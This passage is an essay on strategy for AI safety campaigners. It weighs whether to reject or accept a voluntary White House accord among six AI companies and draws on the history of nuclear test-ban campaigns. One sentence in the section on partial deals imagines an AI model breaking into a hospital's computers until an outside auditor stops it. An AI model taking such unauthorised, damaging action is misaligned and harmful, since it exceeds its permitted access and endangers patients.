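The accord now also has dates, but they apply to the companies' own procedures, and nothing happens to a company that misses one. Campaigners can still use them, because reporters can check whether a company has kept its promise to have an auditor by January 1. In the talks with China, it would be worth asking for a deadline for a written text on military AI, because the current understanding exists only in Bessent's account of it.

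### Organizations that are ready for a sudden event

The antinuclear revival of the late 1970s and the protests against Sentinel both drew on groups that already existed when the news broke. Germany's Green party had grown out of protests against nuclear power. It was threatening the governing party in state elections when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. The government soon decided to close the country's nuclear plants, and the last ones shut in 2023.

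The nuclear record supports this remedy more than any other, though it works slowly and the surviving groups often changed. SANE survived the 1960s by making Vietnam its priority. An AI group might similarly survive by turning to jobs or data centers, but lose its expertise on the original danger. Trigger events also need not be disasters. Public anger over modified crops in Europe grew after the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease, neither of which involved the crops.

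Irreplaceable's unions and civil rights leaders may matter more after an agreement than its two dozen protesters in San Francisco. They bring members and money that do not depend on whether AI is in the news. They will also have other priorities, and a more urgent issue could draw them away, as the Vietnam War drew activists away from the anti-nuclear movement.

### The case for refusing weak deals

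Campaigners did not sign the White House accord and could not have vetoed it, so for them, refusing it means publicly rejecting it as a solution. The best argument for this is that a weak deal can replace a stronger one, as Nixon's limit on the size of tests did in 1974. I. F. Stone complained that disarmament talks were theater, and his complaint applies even better to an accord without enforcement. If people believe the companies have accepted regulation, a politician who proposes a law has to explain why it is still necessary.

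AI campaigners have also been disappointed by moderation before. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits. Several leading AI companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it. Some campaigners concluded that modest proposals meet as much resistance as ambitious ones, so they may as well ask for what they want. One defeat doesn't prove that, and a bolder bill might have failed sooner. Tellingly, though, the industry resisted audits that the bill would have required, and companies have now volunteered for outside audits under an accord that cannot punish them.

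Whether refusing a weak deal works depends largely on what happens without one. In 1993 and 1995 the United States had already stopped testing, so when campaigners blocked a treaty that allowed small explosions, the halt continued. In 1963 open-air tests were likely to continue without a treaty, and a campaign that defeated the partial ban would have brought back the fallout. AI campaigners are in a position like that of 1963, because without the accord the six companies would go on building more capable models with fewer promises. Refusing weak deals would make more sense once a pause or a strict law was in force and companies were offering concessions to end it.

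### The case for accepting partial deals

A partial deal can be worth having even if it weakens the movement behind it. The 1963 treaty kept fallout down even as the protests declined. If an outside auditor stops an AI model from breaking into a hospital's computers, patients benefit even if no one protests the following year. Campaigners who care more about reducing harm than sustaining the movement should count that in the deal's favor.

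Written promises can also become more useful with time, as the 1963 preamble did. The accord is a public statement of what six companies consider responsible, and campaigners can quote it back to them after the next incident. A company that advertises its safety controls and then neglects them might also face a charge of deceiving its customers, the kind of practice the Federal Trade Commission is investigating.

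A stronger agreement may be out of reach for now, because Trump has ruled out international regulation. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally in San Francisco, said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would pull ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. On his reasoning only a treaty would help, and one could plausibly begin with a channel for the American and Chinese governments to report accidents to each other. A quieter movement does not always mean a growing danger. Warhead numbers fell steeply after 1987 while protest faded, because the United States and the Soviet Union no longer expected to fight.

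The main risk in accepting a partial deal is the concessions made to its skeptics. The safeguards the Joint Chiefs of Staff won in 1963 outlasted the public's interest in testing. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors and will coordinate through their own industry forum. If Congress later writes a law, it may start from the standards the companies will have drafted by then. Campaigners who accept the accord could reduce this risk by pressing for a say in those standards now, before anyone writes them.

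The accord may also be less durable than the 1963 treaty, which the Senate ratified and which is still in force. In 2023, AI safety advocates won an executive order from President Biden that required companies to disclose some information about their models, but Trump rescinded it. They also helped shape the European Union's AI Act, which the EU has since moved to delay and weaken. The accord has less legal weight than either, and any of its six signers can abandon it without anyone's permission.
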